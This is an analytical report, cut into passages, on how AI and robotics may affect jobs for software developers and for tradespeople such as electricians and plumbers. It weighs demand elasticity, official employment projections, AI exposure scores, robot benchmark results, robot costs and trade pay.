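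Coding agents still need supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a dataset of open-source developers' sessions with agents in which only 44 percent of the agents' code ended up in the developers' commits. When developers let an agent work without reviewing its code, a practice known as vibe coding, the commits introduced vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of human-only work. These developers had volunteered, so the figures may not apply to professional teams.

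### How much more software people will buy

The best evidence that demand for software is elastic is historical. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) calculates that output per American developer rose 150 percent after inflation between 2003 and 2025. Software output grew faster, at about 9.3 percent a year, so employers needed more developers. Output per developer grew 3.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, though he calls the recent data only suggestive.

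Bessen's figures imply that e is about 2.1 if lower prices were the only reason people bought more software. If output grew by 9.3 percent in each of the 22 years, it multiplied by about 7, while output per developer multiplied by 2.5, so e would be ln 7 ÷ ln 2.5. But people would have bought more software anyway, because of smartphones, faster internet connections and economic growth. If demand would have grown by 4 percent a year with no change in price, e would be about 1.2. If it would have grown by 6 percent a year, e would be about 0.7, and higher productivity on its own would have reduced employment. We therefore can't tell from the historical record whether e is above 1.

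Bessen also describes how demand can become less elastic. In the 19th century, machines removed most of the labour needed to make cloth, and the price fell so far that textile employment grew for decades. By the middle of the 20th century people had enough cloth, so lower prices no longer led them to buy much more, and further automation cut jobs. He thinks the same could happen to software, but is unlikely to happen soon.

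*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a report from OpenAI, places software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand. Richmond produced the estimates by asking an AI model how much more people would buy over two to three years if the price of an occupation's output fell by 10 percent, and describes them as approximations. For teachers, the model's elasticity estimates of 0.3 to 0.45 were well below the 0.72 that economists had estimated from data in Wisconsin. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI creates work for its users.

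App stores provide some evidence against elastic demand. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play and very little on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen on any of the four platforms, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users.

People have limited time for apps, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, while businesses can still turn many manual processes into software. App stores are therefore a poor guide to most developers' prospects, since few developers work for software publishers. But employers outside the software industry mostly pay for software to cut costs or serve customers, and they too will eventually run out of projects worth doing.

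Employment data since 2022 don't yet show AI adding developer jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who estimate that employment in coding jobs has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than it would have without AI. If e, the price elasticity of demand for software, were well above 1 and lower costs had already reached buyers, AI should have raised job growth. Demand may take longer to respond, since a company can cut hiring in a month but may need years to plan new products.

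### Pay when AI takes over part of a job

The formula above holds wages fixed, but automation can push pay and employment in opposite directions. In *Expertise* (2025), the economist David Autor and his MIT colleague Neil Thompson treat a job as a bundle of tasks that need different levels of expertise. If machines take over the simpler tasks, fewer people can do the harder work that remains, so pay rises and employment falls. If machines take over the expert tasks, more people can do what remains, so pay falls and employment rises.

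Their evidence covers American occupations from 1980 to 2018. Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost simple tasks such as data entry and kept the harder problems, so their pay rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks instead lost the tasks that had needed the most skill, and their pay fell while their numbers rose.

For most developers, writing routine code is one of the simpler tasks, while deciding how the parts of a large system should fit together takes expertise. If AI mainly writes routine code, experienced developers should earn more and beginners should find it harder to get in. Junior hiring has fallen, as this predicts, but there is little sign so far that senior pay has risen. If the prediction holds, someone with ten years of experience has a reason to stay in software, but a student has a reason to worry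 about getting a first job.

The prediction reverses if AI also becomes good at system design. A lawyer with a coding agent could then build legal software without a developer, and many more people could do work that developers now do. The number of people making software might rise while experienced developers' pay falls. Narayanan and Kapoor expect otherwise. They note that people had the same hope for FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and argue that the barrier was the judgment needed to make good decisions and answer for the results, not the syntax. The comparison is imperfect, though, because none of those languages could make design decisions.

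### Two forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the number of software engineers not to fall, and probably to grow. They divide the work into three parts: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it. They argue that AI has reduced the work of building, but that the other two parts depend on people. Deciding takes knowledge of users, markets and the organisation's priorities. When AI can make a decision well, competitors can use it too, so companies compete on harder decisions that people still make. Delivering means testing the software and being responsible when it fails. Both require a deep understanding of the system, which takes time to acquire.

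They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who supervises a machine that does the heavy lifting. Their prediction depends partly on what society chooses, because they argue that laws and professional norms can keep people accountable even if AI no longer needs supervision. This could protect jobs in banking or medical software, where a failure has legal consequences, but it would do less for developers at companies that make simple websites.

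The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI to take over the other two layers too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They expect such AI to be able to automate all white-collar work. They think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress.

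Their main reason is an assessment by METR, which spent 11 weeks studying AI research at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Under the AI Futures Project's own model, so large an effect by November 2026 had less than a 4 percent chance. Several simpler methods, such as extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated, also suggest that AI will surpass human researchers between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

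The evidence for the doubled pace has a wide margin of error. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The estimate relies heavily on tasks with clear answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

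Another difficulty is that some forecasts use people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In a METR survey published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew that developers in its first trial had overestimated the benefit.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project used a simple calculation to estimate when AI companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, assumed that AI made engineers at these companies twice as productive, that the gain (the part above 1) doubled every five months, and that the companies would reach this point when AI made engineers 20 times as productive. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings,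 or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. If AI made engineers only 1.2 times as productive today, the gain would have to grow from 0.2 to 19, and the date would move to about May 2029. A large error in the estimate of today's productivity therefore shifts the date by only a year, as long as the gain keeps doubling at the same speed.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the same milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. Forecasts that change this fast are a poor basis for planning a career around a particular year, but most of the group's recent changes have been towards earlier dates.

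Whether jobs survive depends mainly on whether AI stays worse at judgment than at tasks with checkable answers. So far, METR's results support Narayanan and Kapoor, because models that write excellent code still couldn't design a useful test. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that better models alone won't overcome the limits on deciding and delivering. That claim is harder to defend, since part of their case is that current AI is too unreliable to work without supervision, and better models could be more reliable. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

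If AI progress follows the AI Futures Project's forecast, AI will soon be able to do developers' jobs entirely. Developers could then no longer count on demand for software to protect their jobs, however much it grew as prices fell. Employment would not fall to zero immediately, because companies would need time to adopt the new systems and customers or regulators might insist on a human in charge.

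### Reading the official projection

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of software developers will grow by 10 percent between 2025 and 2035, from 1,717,800 to 1,892,600, compared with 3.5 percent for all occupations. A year earlier, it projected growth of about 16 percent between 2024 and 2034. Applied to the 2025 number of developers, the difference between the two rates is about 100,000 jobs. The new projection works out to about 1 percent a year, while Bessen's figures imply growth of nearly 5 percent a year between 2003 and 2025.

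The Bureau of Labor Statistics says its projection is not a forecast, though many career guides quote it as one. According to the technical note to the Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026), the projection assumes that productivity and technology will advance in line with historical experience. The Bureau warns that if technology advances much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results", so the projection is least reliable in the situation that worries developers.

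The Bureau also assumes full employment in 2035, so its projections can't show AI causing mass unemployment. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, its method would show higher output and the same number of jobs. The Bureau could allow for larger gains in some industries than in others, but it has no data to base them on.

The Bureau does make some adjustments for AI. Its factsheet, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, lists computer and mathematical jobs among those where the Bureau expects the most change. It generally adjusts a projection only when it has convincing evidence, because new technologies have usually changed occupations gradually. This caution has often been justified, but it means the projections will lag behind a sudden change.

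The Bureau expects about 106,100 openings a year for developers, quality assurance analysts and testers together. Growth accounts for only about 18,500 of these (185,400 new jobs over ten years), so more than 80 percent come from replacing people who retire or change occupation. If employers let AI cover some of the work of those who leave, many of the openings will never appear. Employers have recently been cutting back by hiring less, so the openings estimate is the least reliable part of the projection for a new graduate.

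The elasticity formula shows roughly how far AI could move the projection. Suppose AI leaves output per developer 50 percent higher at the end of the decade than it would be under the Bureau's historical trend. With e = 1.5, projected growth in the number of developers rises from 10 percent to about 35 percent. With e = 0.5, the number of developers instead falls by about 10 percent, or some 170,000, from its 2025 level.

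## How hard trade work is to automate

In 2026 the physical core of trade work is still very hard to automate. AI software can write an electrician's quotes, but robots fail at most multi-step household tasks even in simulation. How long this will last is much less certain. The exposure scores in career guides can't be used to predict it, because they mostly measure what language models can do and hardly cover robots.

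### The official exposure categories

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics rated the AI exposure of all 831 occupations in its projections. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes how it combined five existing sources. Three are theoretical. One is the Eloundou score, and another comes from a team that had the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo apply Eloundou's method. For the third, researchers asked survey respondents whether ten uses of AI were related to the abilities that jobs require. The other two sources are records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The Bureau then took four steps:

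1. It ranked the occupations within each source from 0 to 1, according to the share of occupations with a lower score.
2. It estimated missing ranks from the other sources and the broad occupational group. This applied to 211 of the 4,155 ranks.
3. It took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks.
4. A clustering algorithm used these two numbers to sort occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

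For example, a trade with theoretical ranks of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35 and usage ranks of 0.05 and 0.15 would get the pair (0.20, 0.10). The algorithm would group it with other occupations that are low on both.

*High-paying jobs booming despite heavy AI exposure* (The News International, 2026) lists software and web developers in the "very high" category of AI exposure, which includes about a quarter of all occupations (206 of 831). Of 47 construction occupations, 45 have low or moderate exposure, according to *AI's Impact on Residential Construction Is Smaller Than You Might Think* (National Association of Home Builders, 2026). The two exceptions are construction managers and building inspectors, who do more planning and paperwork, so electricians and plumbers have low or moderate exposure.

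*Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the Budget Lab at Yale compared seven measures of exposure to AI and found strong agreement that plumbers have minimal exposure. The measures disagreed more about the most exposed jobs. The think tank Brookings, which has extended its research on infrastructure workers to 148 occupations in the wider built environment, also writes that jobs such as electrician and plumber appear well placed to withstand disruption from AI.

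This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the Bureau's five sources rely on Eloundou's approach in some way. Few people doubted that chatbots do little of a plumber's work, and the scores are good evidence for it.

### Why "low" does not mean safe

The Bureau warns that a low rating does not mean an occupation "is safe from future technological change". The categories are relative, so if AI became twice as useful in every occupation, every occupation would stay in the same category. The theoretical sources are also based on AI no better than what existed in mid-2023, and most of the five sources cover only language.

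Robots have welded car bodies in factories for decades, but a score based on conversations with Claude would not reflect this. A welder who repairs pipes in the field faces much less competition from robots than one who repeats the same joint on a production line, even though both have the same occupation code.

All five sources also treat a job as a set of separate tasks. Nordqvist points out that a repair can require diagnosis, access to the site, dexterity and safety checks, and the customer pays for the finished repair. Automating the quote saves the firm some office time, but someone still has to go to the house.

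The categories also do not predict employment. Customer service representatives and web developers both have very high exposure, but the Bureau projects that employment will fall 5 percent by 2035 for the representatives and grow nearly 4 percent for the developers, according to the news site TechInformed.

Some popular scores are weaker still. Karpathy's *US Job Market Visualizer* gives AI-generated exposure scores for 342 occupations. The model's instructions list electricians and plumbers as examples of jobs that score 2 to 3 out of 10, and software developers as an example of 8 to 9, so its scores for these jobs largely repeat the instructions. Karpathy describes the site as a development tool, not a serious economic publication.

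Frey and Osborne had earlier tried to cover physical automation too, by estimating how likely computers and robots were to take over each occupation. Their scores have a mixed record. According to figures from the Chicago Fed, average employment between 2019 and 2024 rose 1.9 percent in occupations they rated low-risk, but it fell more in moderate-risk occupations (6.3 percent) than in high-risk ones (2.6 percent).

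### Why robots find the work hard

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that evolution has refined perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so it seems hard to people but may not need much computation. This observation, now called Moravec's paradox, fits the state of AI in 2026, when agents can finish a day's programming but robots struggle to tidy a simulated kitchen.

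Electricians' work depends heavily on these older abilities. In 2025, virtually all electricians had to work in low postures, such as kneeling or crouching, and 71 percent had to climb stairs or ramps, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). They spent 89 percent of the average workday on their feet. BLS's *Electricians* also lists cramped spaces, great heights and components that weigh up to 50 pounds.

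Trade work is also hard to automate because it relies on touch. Someone pushing a cable through a wall can't see the far end and has to judge from the resistance whether it has caught on a nail or reached a joist. Old plaster crumbles, plasterboard tears, and a rusted screw may turn or snap. A simulator has to model all of this accurately before a robot can learn from it.

Robots also have much less training data than language models. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. No comparable record exists of what hands feel as they work. Companies are building one by having people operate robots remotely, and robots already at work add to it. Bengio expects this data to eventually make physical jobs automatable.

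Robots have trouble with new settings even when the task stays the same. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) finds that general robot models are usually more sensitive to camera angle and to the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) finds that some newer designs, which also predict how a scene will change as the robot acts, cope better with changes in lighting and layout. However, these world action models are slower and still vulnerable to changes in geometry, which differs from one old house to the next.

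Small failure rates also add up over a long job. If a robot gets each step right 89 percent of the time, it will complete a job of 19 independent steps about 11 percent of the time (0.89^19 ≈ 0.11). To finish 95 percent of such jobs, it would need to get each step right 99.7 percent of the time. A robot that notices and corrects its own mistakes could finish as many jobs with a lower success rate per step, so better error recovery matters as much as fewer errors.

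### Rewiring an old house, task by task

The table divides an 80-hour rewiring job into tasks. The hours are invented and the ratings are rough judgements.

| Task | Hours | How far AI or robots could do it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quote, schedule and permit forms | 4 | Software can do most of it |
| Plan the circuits | 4 | Software can draft a plan, but someone has to check it against the house |
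| Trace the existing wiring | 8 | AI can interpret readings that a person takes |
| Open walls and drill through joists | 16 | Very hard for robots, because of hidden pipes and live cables |
| Pull new cable | 20 | Very hard, because the cable bends and the route is out of sight |
| Fit outlets, switches and the main panel | 18 | Hard in a finished house, easier in a new one |
| Test circuits and find faults | 6 | AI can suggest causes, but a person does the testing |
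| Inspection and corrections | 4 | Software can fill in forms, but a person makes corrections and takes responsibility |

The three tasks that are hardest for robots take 54 of the 80 hours. If software halved the 22 hours spent on the quote, the plan, the tracing and the fault-finding, the job would take 69 hours instead of 80, a saving of 14 percent. If the lower price brought in enough extra customers, electricians would have as much work as before.

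Plans also change on site, and an old house may have no blueprints. The career-guidance site CareerExplorer lists tasks that remain with people, including adapting an installation when the framing or existing wiring differs from the blueprints.

Electrical work is easier to automate in new buildings than in existing ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that installing wiring during construction is often less complicated than maintaining it in an existing building, because electricians can reach it more easily. A new data centre also has many identical rooms, which suits both robots and factory-made parts. The construction boom that Jensen Huang uses to promote the trades is therefore concentrated in the electrical work that is easiest to automate, while repairing old houses is probably safer from automation.

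### What robots could do in 2026

Researchers test general robot models, which are meant to handle many tasks, mostly in simulation. The results depend heavily on the test.

| Simulated test | Robot system | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RLBench, 18 short tasks | Leading system | 89.4% |
| LIBERO, tabletop tasks | π0.5, after fine-tuning | 96.9% |
| RoboCasa, kitchen tasks | π0.5, after fine-tuning | 41.4% |
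| RoboCasa365, multi-step tasks left out of the pretraining data | GR00T N1.5 | 42.1% |
| RoboCasa365, the same tasks | OpenRUA | 28.1% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K, long household activities | Winner of the 2025 challenge | 12.4% |

Nordqvist takes the RLBench and BEHAVIOR-1K results from Stanford's AI Index 2026. The winning BEHAVIOR team completed only about one full task in eight.

*Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) reports the LIBERO and RoboCasa figures for π0.5, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. The researchers gave each model the same small amount of extra training before each test. π0.5 nearly always succeeded on LIBERO but completed only 21.5 percent of RoboCasa's pick-and-place tasks, which involve moving an object from one spot to another. The researchers' own model did best on these tasks, at 35.3 percent. A 97 percent success rate therefore means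 little unless the reader knows which test the robot took.

Most robot models learn movements from recorded demonstrations, but in *OpenRUA* (2026), an AI agent writes control programs and revises them while the robot works. In at least some of the runs, the agent was Claude Code, which many software developers use. The system succeeded on 26.3 percent of the multi-step tasks whose templates were in the benchmark's pretraining data and 28.1 percent of those whose templates were not, so it did no worse on unfamiliar tasks. Trained models still do better overall. But if this approach keeps improving, better coding agents will also make robots more capable, and programmers who retrain in the trades could face competition from those agents.

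*RoboLab* (2026) tested general robot models on 120 simulated tasks and found similar weaknesses. Success rates were low overall, and some models lost track of the right object when there were more distracting items around it. An apprentice asked to fetch the grey box by the stairs in a cluttered house faces the same problem.

Tests on real robots are more informative but much smaller. Laboratories own few robots, and differences in their equipment and methods make results hard to compare, as *X2Real* (2026) explains. Videos of a robot doing housework usually don't show how many attempts it took or whether someone was operating it remotely.

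Humanoid robots have become cheap enough for some households. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for its NEO robot at $20,000, with a remote human operator to take over chores the robot had not learned. So far, humanoid robots have been tested more seriously in factories. Figure, another maker, reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina. They placed the same kinds of part in the same fixture all day, whereas rewiring a house involves many different tasks in changing conditions.

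Most robots on building sites do one repetitive job. Dusty Robotics makes a machine that prints the floor plan onto the concrete to show crews where walls and pipes go. TyBot ties together the steel bars that reinforce bridge decks, Canvas developed a machine that finishes drywall, and SAM lays bricks while a mason tidies the joints. Hilti's Jaibot, which drills holes in ceilings for pipes and cable trays, is the most relevant to electricians and plumbers. These machines take over dull, tiring work that helpers and apprentices often do, so a contractor that uses them may need fewer hours from those workers. Robots could therefore reduce the number of training places before they threaten qualified workers' jobs.

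### What a robot costs per useful hour

A robot can be cheap to buy and still cost more than an electrician. The cost of an hour of work as good as an electrician's is roughly

cost per useful hour = (yearly cost ÷ hours on site + supervision per hour) ÷ (speed × share of work done right)

The yearly cost is the purchase price divided by the years of service, plus maintenance, software, insurance and transport. Speed is measured relative to that of a qualified person.

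Suppose a robot costs $60,000, lasts four years and needs $15,000 a year for upkeep. If it spends 1,500 hours a year on site, it costs $20 an hour. The median electrician earned $30.38 an hour in 2025, or about $40 in total cost to the employer, assuming payroll taxes and benefits make up the difference. If one electrician supervises four robots, supervision adds $10 an hour, bringing the cost of each robot to $30 an hour. A robot that works at half an electrician's speed and gets 80 percent of the work right does 0.4 hours' worth of useful work in an hour. Work that an electrician does in an hour for $40 would therefore cost $75 with the robot.

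| Case | Robot per hour | Supervision | Useful work | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in old houses | $20 | $10 | 0.4 | $75 |
| Same robot, given away free | $10 | $10 | 0.4 | $50 |
| Same robot, 6,000 hours a year in a factory | $5 | $10 | 0.4 | $37.50 |
| Full speed, 95% right, 20 robots per supervisor | $20 | $2 | 0.95 | $23 |

With these assumptions, using the robot would cost more than the electrician even if the robot itself were free. Falling humanoid prices are therefore weaker evidence of a threat to electricians than improvements in speed, reliability and supervision. To match the electrician's $40 at the same price and with the same supervision, the robot would have to do 0.75 hours' worth of useful work per hour, nearly twice as much as in the example.

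The factory row shows why factories usually get robots first. The same robot can work day and night there, and nobody has to drive it between houses. The row somewhat overstates the advantage, since a robot that works four times as many hours would wear out sooner.

The formula also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. A loose connection behind a wall can start a fire months later. If the capable robot in the last row caused $20,000 of damage once every 1,000 useful hours, that would add $20 an hour and bring its cost to $43 an hour, slightly more than the electrician's. Electricians make costly mistakes too, so only the difference between the robot's rate and theirs should count, and nobody will know that difference until robots have done the work for years.

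### Lower pay without robots

Trade pay could fall before robots can do the work, if AI lets less skilled people do more of it. A helper could send an AI a photo of a fuse panel and a description of the fault, and get instructions on what to test next. Diagnosis is one of the expert parts of trade work, and Autor and Thompson predict that pay falls and employment rises when technology takes over the expert part of a job.

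Suppose a firm has two qualified electricians, who cost $40 an hour each, and two helpers at $25. If AI guidance let one electrician supervise three helpers, a four-person crew would cost $115 an hour instead of $130. Each crew would need half as many electricians, so the firm would need twice as many crews to keep them all employed. This example overstates the risk to electricians if the helpers work more slowly or if the hard part of the job is physical, since a helper who learns from AI guidance which cable to replace still has to pull it through the wall.

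Yann Riviere, a professional forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Construction Workers*, expects some people to fix things themselves with a chatbot's help instead of calling an electrician or a plumber. He thinks this will remain marginal and that robotics will matter much more. Plumbers would probably lose small jobs first, such as replacing a tap, which help those who are self-employed fill gaps in their week.

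Standardised components can also remove skill from a job without any AI. Plumbers once joined most copper pipes with solder, which takes practice, but many now use plastic pipe with fittings that push or clamp together. The same thing happens in kitchens. Nordqvist reports that the Bureau projects employment of food preparation workers to fall 3 percent by 2035, because restaurants buy more ingredients already washed and cut, and employment of cooks to grow 7 percent. If builders order bathrooms with the pipes already in place, work moves from the site to a factory, where robots are cheaper to use and the pay may be lower.

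But prefabrication has often disappointed its promoters. The American company Katerra raised about $2 billion to make construction cheaper by using factories, and went bankrupt in 2021. Factories need steady orders, while construction rises and falls with interest rates. Large modules are also expensive to move. Standard parts have spread faster than whole factory-made buildings because a plumber can adopt them one job at a time, but they are less useful in old houses, where they must fit whatever is already there.

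### Licences and liability

Most American states require electricians to hold a licence and pass a test on the National Electrical Code, the standard for safe wiring. According to CareerExplorer, electricians are also legally responsible for the work they sign off under a permit. A robot can't hold a licence or be sued, so a contractor who used one would still need a qualified person to take responsibility for the work.

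Licensing rules protect qualified workers more than trainees. A law may require an electrician to supervise a job without limiting how many machines do the work. One electrician could then approve what five used to install, unless the state also limits how many people or machines each electrician may supervise. Some states do limit the number of apprentices per qualified worker, and those limits would also slow the use of AI-guided helpers.

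Insurers may slow the automation of trade work more than licensing boards do, because they need accident records to set premiums, and robots that wire houses have no long record. But once robots have a good safety record, insurers will have a reason to prefer them, and contractors will have evidence to bring to legislators. Licensing could delay the loss of trade work by years, but it would be unwise to plan a thirty-year career assuming the rules won't change.

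### What driverless cars suggest about timing

Google began the self-driving project that became Waymo in 2009. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience the technology within five years. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. The project took about a decade to get from a car that could drive itself most of the time to one that could safely do without a driver.

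The later expansion was much faster. Waymo went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025. But driverless taxis still run only in certain cities, and Waymo's rival Cruise lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in 2024.

Robots in the trades could follow a similar course, with years of disappointing demonstrations and then rapid growth in the places that suit them best. Wiring a house is harder than driving in that an electrician handles hundreds of different objects, while a car mainly has to avoid touching things. It is easier in that a slow robot on an empty building site can stop whenever it is unsure, which a car in traffic often can't do. AI is also much better than it was in 2009, so the same decade of delay is far from certain.

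### Fast and slow forecasts

Nathan Metzger, another professional forecaster on Metaculus, thinks there is "a good chance" that AI-powered robots will be able to do all construction jobs by 2035. The best argument for this early date is that AI could speed up robotics research. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI may surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, thousands of AI systems could be doing research on robot hands and control software by the end of the decade. OpenRUA gives this argument some support by showing that a general AI agent can already control a simulated robot without learning from demonstrations.

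An early date would leave people who retrain now little time to work in their trade before robots could do it. An electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years, so someone who started in 2027 would qualify in 2031 or 2032, three or four years before Metzger's date of 2035. But robots might be able to do the work before they could do it at a competitive price. The United States has about 821,000 electricians' jobs, and even if the first good robots appeared in 2035, companies would need years to build enough of them and the means to repair them.

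Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, argues in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that progress will be slow because companies are trying to teach robots to use their hands mainly from video, which leaves out touch. The human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors of several kinds, and engineers have no established way to record what they sense or to reproduce it in a machine. If he is right, more computing power and video will not be enough, and someone will first have to invent better sensors and collect the touch data.

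The Bureau's projection of 9 percent growth for electricians by 2035 does not account for a sudden breakthrough in robotics.

For repair work in old buildings, slow progress looks more likely than automation by Metzger's date, which would require robots to improve in perception, touch, reliability and cost at the same time. The two outcomes are closer in likelihood for new construction, because builders can change the building to suit the robot. Robots will probably be able to do some parts of a trade many years before others, and a trainee can choose which part to learn.

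The faster forecast would look more likely if robots completed most long tasks in real homes that were new to them, in tests at more than one laboratory, if contractors paid for them without a subsidy from the maker, and if the number of robots each person supervises rose from a few to dozens. If Brooks is right, scores in simulation will keep improving, but robots in homes will still need remote operators and most sales will be to factories and laboratories. Figures on supervision are more useful than a robot's price or a video of it at work, but companies seldom publish them.

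## What trades pay and how many newcomers they can take

Electricians, plumbers and heating technicians earn 20 to 25 percent more than the typical American worker, but less than half as much as the typical developer. The trades have many openings each year, mostly because workers leave. Newcomers usually need a training place before they can fill one of these jobs, and in some programmes applicants far outnumber places.

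### Pay and openings by trade

The pay figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The openings are the Bureau's projections, taken from *Browse by Industry* in O*NET, a government-sponsored database. Total US employment grows 3.5 percent in the same projections.

| Trade | Median pay, May 2025 | Projected growth, 2025–35 | Openings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator installers | $109,910 | Faster than average | 1,900 |
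| Power-line workers | $95,320 | Much faster than average | 10,900 |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | $63,800 | Much faster than average | 42,000 |
| Electricians | $63,190 | 9% | 72,700 |
| Heating technicians | $61,010 | 11% | 40,600 |
| Welders | $51,000 (May 2024) | 2% | 40,300 |

The two best-paid trades have the fewest openings. Elevator installation is the only construction trade on the Bureau of Labor Statistics list with median pay above $100,000, and it has about one opening for every 38 openings for electricians.

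The best-paid tenth of electricians earned more than $108,510. The cutoff was $108,420 for plumbers, according to WageDex, and $95,210 for heating technicians, according to O*NET's *National Wages*. For developers it was $214,670. Even relatively low-paid developers earn more than the typical trades worker. Nine in ten developers earned more than $82,460, well above the electricians' median.

Median pay is higher in construction than across all jobs ($59,540 against $50,980), but mean pay is lower ($65,360 against $69,770), according to the Morris County Economic Development Corporation's *Occupational Employment and Wages Summary*, which reposts the Bureau's figures. Very high salaries pull up the mean for all jobs, and they are rarer in construction.

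Location affects pay more than the choice between plumbing and electrical work does. Plumbers earn $97,314 in Illinois and $48,854 in Florida after adjusting for the cost of living, according to an analysis in Columbia Gorge News.

### Where six-figure pay comes from

Jensen Huang and others promise six-figure pay. Dorsey Hager, who leads the building trades council in Columbus, Ohio, told the union podcast America's Work Force that an apprenticeship is a debt-free path to a six-figure salary. Some tradespeople do earn that much, but usually for one of four reasons.

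Overtime is the most common way to earn more than the median. BLS says electricians can expect it on construction sites and during scheduled maintenance. The official pay survey leaves out overtime, so the median understates what people who work long hours earn. At the median rate of $30.38 an hour, time and a half is $45.57. Ten extra hours a week for 50 weeks would bring an electrician's annual pay to about $86,000. Reaching $100,000 would take about 16 extra hours a week, or a 56-hour week all year.

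A worker on union scale, the hourly rate in a union contract, can earn about $100,000 a year without overtime if the rate is about $48 an hour, 58 percent above the national median. Travel pay can make a job look better paid than it is. An electrician who gets $100 a day for 200 days on a distant site receives $20,000 but spends much of it on lodging.

Business owners' incomes are harder to compare, because the survey leaves out the self-employed, who make up 7 percent of electricians and 8 percent of plumbers. Suppose a plumber with one employee takes in $400,000 a year and pays $130,000 for materials, $75,000 for the employee and $85,000 for vans, insurance and advertising. She keeps $110,000. Part of that is a return on the money she invested and part is pay for evenings spent on quotes, and she also risks making a loss.

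Apprentices earn much less at first. According to the careers site Vault, plumbing apprentices usually start at 30 to 50 percent of an experienced worker's rate and get a pay rise every six months. Fortune (2026) interviewed a 22-year-old electrical apprentice in Virginia who could start on about $42,000 and expected about $71,000 once qualified. The apprenticeship included classes two nights a week.

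### New jobs and replacements

The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines openings as new jobs plus the places of people who leave the occupation, and the table lists the two separately. The figures for plumbers come from its earlier 2024–34 projections, in *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*. The job counts in the last two rows come from O*NET's *District of Columbia Employment Trends* and *California Employment Trends*, which also give national totals.

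| Trade | Jobs at the start | Openings a year | From growth | From replacing leavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 821,000 | 72,700 | 7,600 | 65,100 |
| Plumbers (2024–34) | 504,500 | 44,000 | 2,300 | 41,700 |
| Heating technicians | 440,900 | 40,600 | 4,800 | 35,800 |
| Welders | 437,700 | 40,300 | 1,000 | 39,300 |

About 90 percent of openings for electricians and 97 percent for welders come from replacing workers who leave. These openings are real chances to get a job. Most of the workers who leave aren't retiring, though promoters of the trades often attribute the openings to a wave of retirements. About 7.7 percent of construction trades workers leave their occupation each year, according to Metal Construction News, which cites the Bureau's 2024–34 projections. About 3.1 percent leave the labour force, for retirement or other reasons, and 4.7 percent move to unrelated occupations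 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). The rate for developers is 4.8 percent. According to Data USA's *Plumbers, pipefitters, and steamfitters*, the average plumber was 40.6 years old in 2024, which doesn't suggest a coming wave of retirements.

The growth figures deserve some caution too. In 2005 Plumbing & Mechanical's *Plumbing Workforce To Grow 18 Percent* reported the Bureau's projection that the United States would have 584,068 plumbers' jobs by 2012. The country had 504,500 in 2024. CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* reproduces a later projection that the 480,600 jobs of 2016 would grow by 75,800 by 2026. By 2024 they had grown by about 24,000.

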